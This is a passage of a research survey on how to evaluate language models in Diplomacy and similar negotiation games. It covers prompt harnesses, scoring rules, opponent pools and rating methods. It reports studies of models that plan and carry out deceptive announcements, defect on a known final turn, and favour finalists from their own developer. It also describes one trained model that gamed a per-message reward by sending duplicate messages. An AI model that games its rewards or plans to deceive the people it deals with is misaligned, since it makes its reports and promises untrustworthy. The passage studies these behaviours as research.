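Comparing prompts over full games is slow and expensive, since an early alliance or a lucky guess can change the rest of the game. Duffy and colleagues instead use Critical State Analysis. They save the game at one moment, change one thing, such as a paragraph of the prompt, and replay that phase 30 to 120 times. They then compare the results with unchanged replays of the same phase.

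A replay uses about one-eightieth of the tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) that a full game to 1930 does. Running 120 replays cost less than $10. Twenty full games cost $15 when the model under test was Mistral-Small and $250 when it was o3, even though small models played the other six powers.

The researchers used the method to find out which parts of the prompt helped Devstral-Small, playing all seven powers, give orders that worked. Three changes each produced a clear improvement, and all three together did best:

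- **Repeating the legal moves.** The prompt already contained them among the details for each unit. A short list at the end, with nothing else in it, still helped.
- **Explaining support, with twelve worked examples.** Oddly, this did little for the success of support orders. Most of the improvement came in ordinary moves.
- **Leaving out past orders.** The model had tended to be influenced by orders from earlier turns, even though the position had changed.

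The last result may not apply to stronger models. When Ni and colleagues added the previous three phases to their prediction test, GPT-6-Sol's share of fully correct boards rose from 40.5% to 53.3%, while its sibling GPT-6-Luna's fell from 29.1% to 27.8%. Predicting a board is a different task from choosing orders, but the contrast suggests that a harness tuned on a small model could leave out history that a larger one would use. Past orders also show which neighbours kept their word, so an evaluator who removes them from the order prompt should probably keep them in the negotiation prompt.

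Critical State Analysis has limits. A hundred replays of one position give a precise result for that position but little information about any other. Spreading the same number of replays over a dozen positions, taken from different powers and stages of the game, would be better. The share of orders that succeed is also an incomplete measure of play, because a model can raise it by playing timidly and moving only into empty provinces. And a single phase ends before a betrayed neighbour can retaliate. Duffy and colleagues also used the method to study persuasion, where the immediate response is easier to observe, but measuring the long-term value of a reputation requires longer games.

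### Whose score is it?

If changing the prompt can take a model from three wins to nine, a Diplomacy score reflects both the model and the harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks in general, the harness often affects the score more than the choice among models of similar ability does. On one programming test, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another under a shared harness, while changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. They propose that researchers either use one published harness for every model or test each model under several and report how much the results vary.

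*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers the nearest comparison in board games. Its games have no negotiation, but several players compete for the same resources. In Splendor, where players buy cards that make later purchases cheaper, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max finished ahead of 33.3% of its opponents with the OpenCode harness and 91.7% with the Qwen Code harness, against the same opponents and from the same starting positions. The model did better with Qwen Code in all six matched scenarios, but the p-value was 0.125 after correction for the number of comparisons, and the researchers call for replication. Two other models swapped places when the harness changed, but that could be chance.

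Other results suggest that such large effects are unusual. Across all ten games in the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 75.4% under one harness and 75.6% under another. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on AI research tasks, three models ranked in the same order under three harness settings. On general tasks, *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports gaps between the best and worst harness of 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models, but 39.2 points for a Qwen model. Scores from a well-known harness are probably fair for most models and badly distorted for a few, and an evaluator can't tell which models are affected without trying another harness.

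The way a model receives information can distort its test results. Yan and colleagues used a version of Duffy and colleagues' harness in which the model calls tools to look up the board, list legal orders, send messages and finish the phase. One of their two training runs stalled, and they traced the difference to the tool that ends a phase, which the model in the stalled run never learned to use properly. Someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that this model was bad at Diplomacy.

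*LLM CHESS* (2025) found a similar problem in a simpler game. Two reasoning models played better when the prompt supplied information they otherwise had to request through tools. Changing how the board was written out raised o4-mini's result by more than 15% but made little difference to Grok 3 Mini.

A prompt that only describes the board mostly tests map-reading, which is a reason to also give models paths, legal orders and examples. A model that can't read the board shows nothing about its ability to negotiate. If it holds with most of its units and gets its support orders wrong, its allies will learn to ignore it, however well it writes.

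Such help does not always raise a weak model's score, and a poor harness can hide a strong model's ability. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models wrote their own harnesses for a set of puzzle games. Harnesses written by OpenAI's Sol did not improve the scores of the weaker models Terra and Luna. Harnesses written by Anthropic's Sonnet led to scores close to the minimum, even when Sol was playing.

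The more useful distinction for an evaluator interested in negotiation is between information and advice. A list of legal orders helps a model carry out whatever it has decided to do. The slogan "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" pushes it toward a decision, and is also false, because a unit that holds at the right moment can save a centre. Version 1's instruction to support one's own attacks before an ally's is worse for studying negotiation, because it tells the model how loyal to be. If Germany then neglects France's attack on Belgium, the evaluator learns little about how the model would treat its allies without that instruction.

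Some studies give such advice openly. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, the negotiating model receives a compact summary of the board, the latest orders and its conversation with one other country. It is told to get the other player to make moves that benefit its own position. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 plays all seven states in a variant set in ancient China, each with a persona drawn from historical and philosophical texts. These designs suit studies of persuasion or of assigned characters, but they would not show how a model bargains without being told what sort of negotiator to be.

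### What to hold fixed and what to report

To compare models, an evaluator should give every player the same board description, prompts, number of negotiation rounds, message limits and access to past messages and orders. The rules for retries and substitute orders should also be the same, as should the time limit, which should be long enough for the slowest model. The list of legal orders should include supports for other powers' units, so that a model can write an order to help an ally as easily as one to attack it. If the evaluator tunes the prompt for one model, the others need the same amount of tuning.

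Each model should play under a plain prompt, which explains the rules and scoring without recommending a style, and again under a prompt that urges attack. If the same model breaks more promises than the others under both prompts, the finding is much stronger than a result from either alone. If the models' ranking changes between prompts, the evaluator should publish both results and not average them. Critical State Analysis makes a first check practical, but full games are still needed to learn whether the difference affects who wins.

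The report should include the complete prompts, the harness version and the exact model settings, including how much reasoning each model could do. It should also give each model's rate of invalid orders, broken down by number of units, and its number of timeouts and retries. Holds that a model chose should be counted separately from holds that the software substituted. Likewise, if Germany agrees to support France and the engine rejects its order, the log should record a failed attempt to help rather than a broken promise.

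## Scoring a seven-player game

When a game stops, the evaluator must turn the final board into a score for each of the seven players. The simplest method is to record who won, but six players lose whenever somebody wins, and many games have no winner. Agar's *The National Diplomacy Championship Finals 1995* describes outright victories in tournaments as rare and agreed draws as more common, with other games still unfinished at the agreed final year. Evaluators of language models also stop games early, partly to save money. Duffy and colleagues stopped theirs at the end of game year 1925.

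If only a solo counts, a model that finishes with 17 centres scores zero, the same as one that lost its last centre in 1903, and it takes many games to tell the two apart. Most scoring rules therefore give some credit for less than a solo. Players have never settled on a single system, and the World Diplomacy Database lists many tournament systems based on centres, rank, draws or a mixture of these.

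### Four rules and one position

Solo-only scoring gives 1 to a player who reaches 18 centres and 0 to everyone else. Under draw-size scoring, a solo also takes everything, but if nobody wins, the survivors share the point equally. Sum-of-squares scoring treats a solo in the same way and otherwise gives player *i*, who holds C_i centres, this share:

S_i = C_i² / (C_1² + C_2² + … + C_7²)

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) lists draw-size and sum-of-squares as the two most common ways to score a draw. Most AI research, including the work on CICERO, has used sum-of-squares, so CICERO's 25.8% was its average share under that system.

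Duffy and colleagues devised their own rule, the Game Score:

Game Score = Y_alive + SC + W × (Y_max − Y_win)

Y_alive is the year in which the player was eliminated or, for a survivor, the final year. SC is the number of centres the player held at that point. W is 1 for a player that wins outright and 0 otherwise, so the last term rewards an early solo win. The formula doesn't specify the year from which to count, but the published averages run from 29.4 to 41.2, which makes sense only if years are counted from 1900, so that 1925 is worth 25 points.

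Suppose a game stops at the end of 1925 with France on 14 centres, Germany on 10, Turkey on 6 and England on 4. The other three powers have been eliminated.

| Power | Centres | Solo-only | Draw-size | Sum-of-squares | Game Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 14 | 0 | 25% | 56.3% | 39 |
| Germany | 10 | 0 | 25% | 28.7% | 35 |
| Turkey | 6 | 0 | 25% | 10.3% | 31 |
| England | 4 | 0 | 25% | 4.6% | 29 |

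The squares are 196, 100, 36 and 16, which add up to 348, so France's share is 196/348. A power eliminated in 1912 would get nothing under the first three rules and 12 under Game Score.

If France captures one more centre before the game stops, its sum-of-squares share rises to 62.8% if the centre comes from Germany and to 60.8% if it comes from England. The square of France's centre count grows by 29 in both cases. But Germany's square would fall by 19, from 100 to 81, and England's by only 7, so taking the centre from the stronger rival leaves a smaller total to divide by. Either capture adds one point under Game Score. Neither changes France's draw-size score, because all four powers are still alive.

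### What each rule rewards

Draw-size scoring gives players two strong motives. Everyone but France has to stop France from reaching 18 centres, since a solo win would cut their scores from 25% to nothing. After that, the three larger powers all gain by eliminating England, which would raise each of them to 33%, whoever did the fighting. But Brandon Fogel, who helped design a rival tournament system, calculated in the players' magazine Diplomacy World (2020) that only 16% of possible captures raise the capturing player's draw-size score. A model playing for draw-size score might therefore stop expanding at four centres if its position seemed safe, and an evaluator would be wrong to take its passivity for weakness.

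Sum-of-squares gives a player a reason to fight for every centre, but it also makes second place attractive. Germany's 28.7% is twice an equal seventh. If France and Germany each took one centre from Turkey and one from England, France would rise to 61% and Germany to 34%. Germany would gain, but France would then have 16 centres and could take the whole score by gaining two more. The rule also gives very small powers little to play for. If France took three of England's four centres, England's share would fall to about 0.2%. A player in the webDiplomacy discussion *Moderate scoring systems* complained that people with one or two centres had basically no incentive to fight for survival. They may instead give their last centres to a friend or to whoever hurt them least, which can decide the game.

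Game Score rewards survival more than anything else. Surviving until 1925 accounts for 25 of France's 39 points and 25 of England's 29. In Duffy and colleagues' tests, the evaluated model always played France, which starts with three centres, so it could have scored 28 by keeping those three until 1925. The weakest model in the published table, Google's Gemma-3-12B, averaged 29.4.

The formula also gives players little reason to stop a leader. If Germany wins outright, England keeps its points for years and centres, whereas under the two shared-point rules it would score zero. A weak power has no reason to join a coalition against Germany unless its own centres are in danger. This is a serious drawback in a test of alliance-building, because the threat of a solo win normally forces rivals in Diplomacy to cooperate.

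A late solo also earns little extra. A player that reaches 18 centres in 1925 scores 43, one point more than a player that stops at 17. An early solo should earn more, but how much depends on how the software implements the formula. As printed, the formula credits a winner with every year up to the final one, so a solo in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. If the software counted only the years played, the bonus would just make up for the unplayed years, and every solo with 18 centres would score 43. Anyone reusing the formula should check the code to see which version it uses. Under either version, scores from games with different final years aren't comparable.

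Duffy and colleagues defend their results partly by noting that Game Scores correlate (r = 0.651) with the same models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers. This suggests that generally capable models do better at Diplomacy, but it doesn't show that a year of survival should be worth exactly as much as a supply centre.

Other rules emphasize first place. Guan and colleagues scored Richelieu's games with C-Diplo, a tournament system that divides 99 points among the players. A solo earns 93, and the player with the most centres in a drawn game earns 37. France would therefore get 37 in the example whether it led by four centres or by one. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* goes further in its Chinese variant, where a state wins by holding 14 of the 27 centres or by having the most after 20 rounds.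 Nearly every game therefore has a winner, though that winner may lead by only one centre.

Tournament organisers often mix these incentives. NADF's *World DipCon 2025 Tournament Rules and Scoring* (2024), the rules for that year's world championship, gave 400 points for a solo. In a game without one, each centre earned 10 points, a sole leader got 2 extra points per centre, and the survivors divided another 60. In the example, France would score 183, Germany 115, Turkey 75 and England 55, so a solo would be worth more than double France's score. If a player did solo, the other survivors got only 4 points per centre, which gave them a good reason to prevent it.

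Human players adapt to such details. Under Fogel's system, Tribute, each of the other survivors gives the leader a point for every centre the leader holds above six. In the example, France would get 54.5 points out of 100 and Germany 18.5. Second place earns so little that allies have a reason to finish level, and in the first round of one Chicago tournament, five of the seven games ended with tied leaders. The event's format probably contributed, because many players needed only a moderate score to reach the final table.

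In the *Tournament Diplomacy Player Guide* (2004, revised 2025), the tournament veteran Edi Birsan advises players to work out before an event what they would score on several different final boards. An evaluator who did the same would notice, for example, that Game Score barely distinguishes 17 centres from a last-minute solo. For a study of coalitions, draw-size or sum-of-squares is the better main score, since under both a rival's victory lowers everyone else's score. The evaluator should also publish every power's final centre count and year of elimination, so that others can apply a different rule to the same games.

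### The last turn

A known final year can give allies a reason to attack each other on the last turn. Suppose France and Germany have been allies for ten years and are writing their orders for Fall 1925, the final turn. Under sum-of-squares, Germany would raise its share from 28.7% to 35.4% by taking one centre from France, and taking two would give each country 42.4%. France would have no turn left to retaliate. Under draw-size, the same attack would gain Germany nothing, so its incentive to attack depends on the scoring rule as well as the date.

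A simple calculation shows why the date is so important. Let G be the points Germany gains from the stab, and let L be what French retaliation would cost it in each later year. If the game ends after any given year with probability q, Germany can expect (1 − q)/q more years of retaliation, and the stab pays only if:

G > L × (1 − q)/q

If the game has a one-in-five chance of ending each year, the immediate gain has to exceed four years of retaliation. In a final year that everyone knows about, q is 1, the right-hand side is zero, and any gain is enough. Real retaliation varies from year to year, but a more careful model would show the same contrast.

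Birsan writes that a fixed deadline makes tournament players far more cutthroat in the last two years, and warns them to guard against attacks that would be a "suicide stab" in a game without a deadline. He also finds that short games change the opening. With a 1907 deadline, England more often sends a fleet into the Channel on the first turn, and Italy more often attacks Austria at Trieste. An evaluator who shortens games to save money may therefore make the models more aggressive from the start. *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments* describes winners who colluded with another player to take five or six centres on the last move, and recommends counting no more than 18 centres, a cap that Game Score lacks.

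Evidence from a much simpler game suggests that some current language models react to a known ending. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on games that included repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can gain more in that round by defecting. The prompt gave the number of rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 99% to 100% of the time at the start and 56.9% of the time in the last round, compared with roughly 10% to 20% in the last round for people in similar experiments.

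Smaller models may not react to an announced final round at all. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters contributed its usual amount in that round at all but one of the randomness settings tested. It did contribute more when the game had no fixed end, so it responded to the general description of the game without working out what the last round allowed.

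These games had no map, no third parties and no long private conversations, but if the same differences carry over to Diplomacy, two models could look equally loyal until 1924 and very different in 1925. Duffy and colleagues' prompts include the final year, so their models had the information needed to plan a last-turn stab. Evaluators who use a fixed end date should report betrayals in the last two game years separately.

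Hiding the date is a better solution. In the last round of the 2025 world championship, only the directors knew the finishing time, which was between 1.30 and 3.30 in the afternoon. Software can do the same by drawing a final year at random before each game, for example from 1920 to 1925, and telling the models only the range. Ending the game with the same probability after each year is better still, because models given a range know that 1925 must be the last year. The evaluator should use the same set of final years for every model, so that none gets longer games by luck.

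### Telling the models the rule

A scoring rule can influence a model's decisions only if the model knows it. In their published prompts, Duffy and colleagues told the models to win outright by taking 18 centres but did not mention the Game Score, which gave the models most of their points for surviving.

Suppose Germany, with 10 centres, gambles on a solo in 1920, fails, and finishes with 5. It scores 30 for following its instructions, but would have scored 35 if it had ignored them and guarded its borders. The Game Score still fairly describes what happened on the board, but the lower score isn't evidence that Germany was bad at pursuing its goal. A cautious model's higher score also doesn't show that it chose caution to gain points.

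*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier analysis of a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same researchers. They had compared the models with perfectly rational players who know when the game will end and should therefore defect in every round. But the prompts never mentioned an end, and cooperation can be perfectly rational when the end is unknown. The models' cooperation rate, which stayed at 89% to 95% through all 15 rounds, had looked like a departure from rational play but may not have been one. The paper withdraws the comparison and keeps the cooperation rate only as a description of behaviour.

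A scoring rule affects a model's behaviour much more directly when the model is trained on it. Yan and colleagues trained their Qwen3 model with a reward of 1 point for each centre gained, a penalty of 1 point for each lost, and some smaller rewards and penalties. One of these gave 0.02 points per message during movement phases, presumably to encourage negotiation. Fifty messages therefore earned as much as the basic reward for gaining a centre, and the model learned to send duplicates. It also began writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. Message counts would therefore have been a misleading measure of its diplomatic effort.

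For a model not trained on the game, the prompt should state the scoring rule and work through one example, such as the four-power position above. The evaluator can then use Critical State Analysis to check whether the model applies the rule, by replaying a late position under draw-size scoring and again under sum-of-squares. A model that understands the rules should put less effort into taking single centres under draw-size. If the model's orders stay the same, its score measures how well its usual style happens to fit the rule.

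### Welfare Diplomacy: a different payoff

Splitting a fixed point total among the players keeps the game zero-sum, so Mukobi and colleagues changed the scoring in Welfare Diplomacy. A power may keep fewer units than its centres would support, and after each Winter it receives Welfare Points equal to its centres minus its units. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no single winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as it can.

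If France has five centres and five units, it earns nothing that year. If it disbands three units, it earns three points, and it can earn three more every year that nobody attacks it. But the fewer units it keeps, the easier it is to attack. Players need to agree on who gets which centres, disarm together, and be ready to punish anyone who rearms.

Mukobi and colleagues proved that such agreements can hold on a simplified board with at least six players. Each player takes one neutral centre, all disband their units in the same year, and the others jointly seize the centres of anyone who breaks the agreement. No player can then gain by deviating alone, unless they disarm two years before the end. In that case, a cheat has time to rebuild and capture undefended centres, but the others have too little time to punish it. Otherwise, disarming earlier is better for everyone.

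The researchers also considered keeping the ordinary units and scoring the square root of each player's centres. In the earlier position, France would gain only 0.13 by taking a centre from England, and England would lose 0.27. This scoring would also discourage conquest, but they expected players to capture the neutral centres and then hold their positions, which requires much less cooperation than agreeing to disarm.

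To measure how well a group did, they used Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' average yearly points together. They reported its seventh root:

Root Nash welfare = (u_1 × u_2 × … × u_7)^(1/7)

If all seven players earn 2 points a year, root Nash welfare is 2. If six earn 2.33 and the seventh earns nothing, the ordinary average is still about 2, but root Nash welfare is zero, so a group can't get a high score by sacrificing one member. The highest possible score on the standard map is about 4.8, reached when the players divide the centres almost evenly and all disarm in the first year.

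The researchers ran five ten-year games for each model, with copies of it in all seven seats. GPT-4 reached the highest joint welfare, and Claude 2.0 also did better than random players. Several other models did only as well as random players or worse. Players captured far fewer centres from one another than in standard Diplomacy.

They then tested whether the peace would survive an aggressor. An exploiter behaved like the GPT-4 players until the others had ten or fewer units between them or three years had passed. It then handed its orders to a program trained for standard no-press Diplomacy, which set about conquering its neighbours. Once it held more than ten centres, or with two years left, it switched back to GPT-4 to disarm and collect points. For a single exploiter, the measure was:

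Exploitability = the largest value, over five starting powers, of (points when exploiting − points when playing normally)

A single exploiter profited at the other players' expense. Adding a second did not raise the measure, because the two had to share the gains. The victims often kept disarming while a neighbour attacked, and they rarely organised a joint defence. Mukobi and colleagues call them "extremely dovish and credulous". The size of the exploiters' gain is less certain, because the researchers ran only one game for each starting power and reported the largest difference, which tends to come from a lucky game.

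Several generations of models have replaced GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, which date from 2023, so these results can't show whether current models are as easy to exploit. The game remains in use in *DSGBench* (2025), a collection of strategy games for testing language models. In one logged game, a player makes non-aggression pacts with its neighbours, then disbands two units in the first winter after seeing other powers do the same.

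*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* used a more recent model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, in all seven seats. Groups reached higher Nash welfare when they could talk than when they were silent or exchanged random messages, so the content of their messages helped. When the researchers split the players into two language groups and put a translation program between them, joint welfare stayed fairly stable, but the number of failed orders and collisions varied more. A group can therefore score well on welfare despite a good deal of confusion on the board. Conflicts were more frequent in games where the translator had turned "disarmament" into "armament".

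The study had no exploiter, and its games lasted only four years. Mukobi and colleagues' aggressor could wait three years before attacking and stopped attacking two years before the end, so a four-year game would leave it little or no time for conquest. To test whether a current model can defend a peace as well as make one, an evaluator should return to ten-year games, place an exploiter in each of the seven seats in turn, and play each case several times. The evaluator should report the victims' scores beside the exploiter's, because a group that ruins itself to punish an attacker has also failed to keep the peace.

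## Choosing the opponents

A model's results in any version of Diplomacy depend partly on who plays the other six powers. In Welfare Diplomacy, for example, the exploiter exposed a weakness that had not appeared in games among seven copies of GPT-4. Evaluators have put the same model in every seat (self-play), set one model against six copies of a fixed opponent, or had different models play each other.

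### Seven copies of one model

Self-play is the easiest setup to run because there are no opponents to choose. Each game also yields seven records of the same model's behaviour and shows how the model acts among players that reason as it does, including how readily they make peace and whether they keep their promises.

Having a model play only against itself can't show how strong it is. Under draw-size or sum-of-squares scoring, the seven players' shares always add up to 100%, so the model averages 14.3% whether it plays well or at random. Welfare Diplomacy is an exception because its total isn't fixed.

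Win rates for the two sides of a hidden-team game are also hard to interpret in self-play. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models in 22 social games. In Werewolf, GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of their games against other models. When GPT-5-mini played both sides, its villagers faced better liars and won 63% of games, while its werewolves won 37%.

An agent that carries lessons from one game to the next can also adapt too closely to its own way of playing. *PillagerBench* (2025) describes an agent that played two Minecraft team games against a copy of itself. In one game, it began 3 points ahead of built-in opponents and was 5.2 points behind them after 20 episodes of self-play. It improved in the other game, where the opposing team had little effect on a player's goals. The tests were small, but Diplomacy is much more like the first game, since a power can achieve little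 without its neighbours' help.

### One model against six weaker ones

Duffy and colleagues ranked models by having each play France against six copies of Devstral-Small. Every model faces the same opponents, so none scores higher by drawing easier ones. Using a weaker model for the opponents also keeps the cost down.

But the score then measures how well a model plays against Devstral-Small. If Devstral-Small believed nearly every offer of support, a model that lied constantly would do well, and one that was good at winning over suspicious neighbours would get no credit for that skill.

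Some evidence suggests that models adjust to their opponents. Duffy and colleagues report that Kimi-K2 dominated weaker opponents with aggressive play but became markedly restrained against stronger ones. They take this as a sign that it was modelling its opponents, but they give no figures for the change, and it may simply be that a power under attack has fewer chances to be aggressive. In either case, an evaluator who had seen Kimi-K2 play only weak opponents would have misjudged how it behaves against strong ones.

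Testing against fixed opponents can also rank two players in the wrong order. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) compared methods that use a language model to write and improve strategies for an adversarial game. Strategies from one method, ShinkaEvolve, scored higher against the fixed opponents than strategies from another, OpenEvolve, but OpenEvolve's did better when the two sets played each other.

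The problem could get worse once developers know which opponent to expect. In *MARSHAL* (2025), agents trained against fixed expert opponents overfitted to them, learning habits that didn't carry over to other situations. A developer who trained a model against the opponents in a well-known Diplomacy benchmark could cause the same overfitting, even by accident.

### What changes when different models meet

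*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-play with mixed groups. Groups of five agents played six simple games for ten rounds, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In 18 conditions all five agents used the same model, and in 108 one or two used a different one. The researchers ran each condition 20 times.

A round resembles a Diplomacy turn with only one promise in it:

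1. Each agent privately writes down what it intends to do and what it will tell the others.
2. The agents announce their intentions publicly, one after another. Nothing binds them to these announcements.
3. After hearing all the announcements, each agent privately chooses its action.

The agents then see what everyone did and rate one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Each agent sees its own ratings again when it plans the next round.

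The private plan makes it possible to distinguish a planned lie from a change of mind. If an agent plans to order an expensive meal, announces a cheap one and then orders the expensive one, the researchers call the deception premeditated. They measure how common this is as follows:

Premeditation rate = broken announcements that also contradicted the private plan / all broken announcements

In the conditions with the most deception, the rate was above 90%. But GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. The broken announcements there were usually honest when GPT-5.2 made them, and it switched to a different action afterward.

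The high figures may partly reflect the prompt, which asked each agent separately what it would do and what it would say, suggesting that the two might differ. The prompt also showed the agent its plan again before the final choice, which probably made the agent more likely to follow it. The results show that these models can write a deceptive plan and carry it out, but are weaker evidence of how often a model would form such a plan without being asked for one. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the decision.

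No model was honest or dishonest in every game, so a model's honesty in one game is a poor guide to its honesty in another. In self-play, Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in Weakest Link, a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, but broke 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma. GPT-5.2 ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama from 10.2% to 98.6%.

The effect of mixing models was clearest in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split the bill equally. An expensive meal is worth 10 points to the person who eats it and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap one is worth 5 and adds 2. Each diner gets 5 − 2 = 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and 10 − 8 = 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. A single diner who orders the expensive meal while the other four order the cheap one gets 10 − 16/5 = 6.8, and the others get 1.8 each.

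These are the average points per round, with the lone agent announcing first in the mixed groups:

| Group | Lone agent | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Five Llamas | – | 2.99 |
| Five GPTs | – | 2.00 |
| Five Claudes | – | 2.00 |
| One Llama, four GPTs | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claudes | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One GPT, four Llamas | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| One Claude, four Llamas | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| One Claude, four GPTs | 2.00 | 2.00 |

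A self-play test would have ranked Llama first, but among GPTs or Claudes it came last by a wide margin. The gap appeared in the first round and didn't close in the next nine. Announcing last didn't help Llama, and its average among four Claudes fell to −0.10.

Shi and colleagues explain this by saying that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts to it, while GPT and Claude treat it as non-binding. This explanation fits the mixed games better than the Llama-only ones. When five Llamas played together, they usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They were also ignoring one another's announcements, and everyone gained. Llama may simply have a habit of ordering the cheap meal, which benefits everyone when all the players are Llamas but is easy for other models to exploit.

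In the conference version of their abstract, Shi and colleagues report payoff gaps of up to 5.00 points. Their full results include a gap of 8.51 in the El Farol game, although the paper's text describes the gaps in that game as minimal. Agents in El Farol choose whether to go to a bar, which earns them 10 points if fewer than half of them go and −5 otherwise. Staying at home earns nothing. Llamas tended to announce that they would go and then stay at home, so a lone Claude among four Llamas had the bar to itself and averaged 8.55. The Llamas averaged 0.04, about the same as when they played without Claude. Claude's presence didn't make them worse off, so a payoff gap alone doesn't prove exploitation. An evaluator also needs to know what the other agents would have earned without the newcomer.

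Cooperation that looks perfect in self-play can depend on all the players being the same model. Five Claude players chose the highest effort in every round of Weakest Link and earned the maximum of 5.00 each. When the group included one GPT player, which announced first, everyone's average fell to about 3.8.

The players in all these games kept the same partners throughout. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when partners change. They had six models play the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 in single games and 0.59 when they played the same partners repeatedly. They averaged 0.32 when they got new partners each round and a record of how those partners had recently behaved. Adding the records of those partners' earlier partners lowered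 the average to 0.23.

The models' ranking also changed. Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning off, earned the most with fixed partners and the least with changing ones, while Qwen3-30B rose from fifth to first. The margins of error are wide, so the exact order is uncertain, but a model that cooperates well with a long-standing partner clearly may not do so with a new one. This could matter midway through a Diplomacy game. If France's German ally is eliminated in 1908, France has to win over another power that has only seen how France treated Germany.

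Tewolde and colleagues conclude that in games like these, an agent's performance can be measured only relative to a population of agents. In one of their games, Qwen3-30B placed second when all six models were equally common. When the researchers then simulated users switching to whichever models were doing best, Qwen finished second from last.

### Rating models at mixed tables

When different models play in the same game, a win over strong opponents should count for more than a win over weak ones. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) accounts for opponent strength statistically. Its game is modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven randomly drawn models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models.

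The ratings come from a simplified Plackett–Luce model, which gives each player *i* a positive skill number λ_i. The player's chance of winning is its share of the total skill at the table:

P(i wins) = λ_i / (sum of λ for all players at the table)

Murphy estimated a skill of 5.64 for GPT-5.5, 3.10 for GPT-5.2 and 2.86 for GPT-5.3-Codex. These add up to 11.60, so if the three models played one another, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64/11.60 = 48.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 26.7% and GPT-5.3-Codex 24.7%. Replacing GPT-5.3-Codex with Kimi K2.5, which has an estimated skill of 0.81, would reduce the total to 9.55 and change the chances to 59.1% for GPT-5.5, 32.5% for GPT-5.2 and 8.5% for Kimi.

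The skill estimates are numbers chosen to make the observed winners likely. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, while an average player would win one in seven. Its lead over GPT-5.2 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the method uses only the winner of each game, so a player that loses the final vote gets no more credit than one eliminated in the first round. It therefore needs many games to separate models of similar strength.

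The formula also makes the strong assumption that a third player can lower two players' chances of winning but can't change the ratio between them. GPT-5.5 is 1.8 times as likely to win as GPT-5.2 at both tables above, and under the formula it would be at any other table. Negotiation games often violate this assumption, because a weak player can decide which of two strong ones wins.

Murphy found that when the two finalists came from different companies, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support the one from their own company (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The preference was strongest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. The estimate for Anthropic's models was 3.7 points, but it and the estimates for Google's and xAI's were too uncertain to rule out chance. The players had anonymous names, so the voters were probably responding to a familiar style or way of arguing.

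This could distort the ranking, because eleven of the 49 models were OpenAI's, so those models had more voters from their own developer. It is less likely to explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, since both come from OpenAI. Murphy acknowledges that the finding casts doubt on a rating that ignores which other models are playing.

SocialGym (He and colleagues) suggests that a single rating can work well when the schedule is balanced and there are many kinds of game. Its main tournament balanced how often each pair of models met and never matched a model against itself. Recalculating each model's rating separately against the strongest, middle and weakest opponents changed it by only 8 Elo points on average, or about one percentage point of expected score in an even match.

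However, that check grouped opponents only by strength, so it would not detect a preference for models from the same company. Only 6% of the matches behind the ratings came from the two games built around forming alliances. Diplomacy players spend most of their time on alliances, so who the opponents are probably matters more in Diplomacy.

### A design for Diplomacy

An evaluator should start with a published pool of opponents, listing the exact version and settings of each. The pool should include strong and weak models from several companies. Some should have downloadable weights, so that others can still run them after a company withdraws its older models. The evaluator should also keep a few opponents secret until the tests are over. *Beyond Static Evaluation* did something similar by testing strategies against five opponents used in their training and five that were not.

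The main games should have seven different models at each table, identified to one another only by the names of their powers. Games against six copies of a cheap model are still useful for finding software bugs and for comparing successive versions of one model.

Each model should play every power equally often. Duffy and colleagues tested models only as France, which they list as a limitation of their study. The simplest rotation moves every model along one seat after each game, so each plays all seven powers in seven games. But this keeps the models in the same positions relative to each other. If the powers rotate in alphabetical order, one model will play France while another plays Germany, but the two will never play with those powers swapped.

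A slightly longer schedule solves this. Number the models 0 to 6 and the powers 0 to 6. Each game has its own pair of numbers *a* and *b*, and model *m* plays this power:

Power = remainder of (a × m + b) ÷ 7

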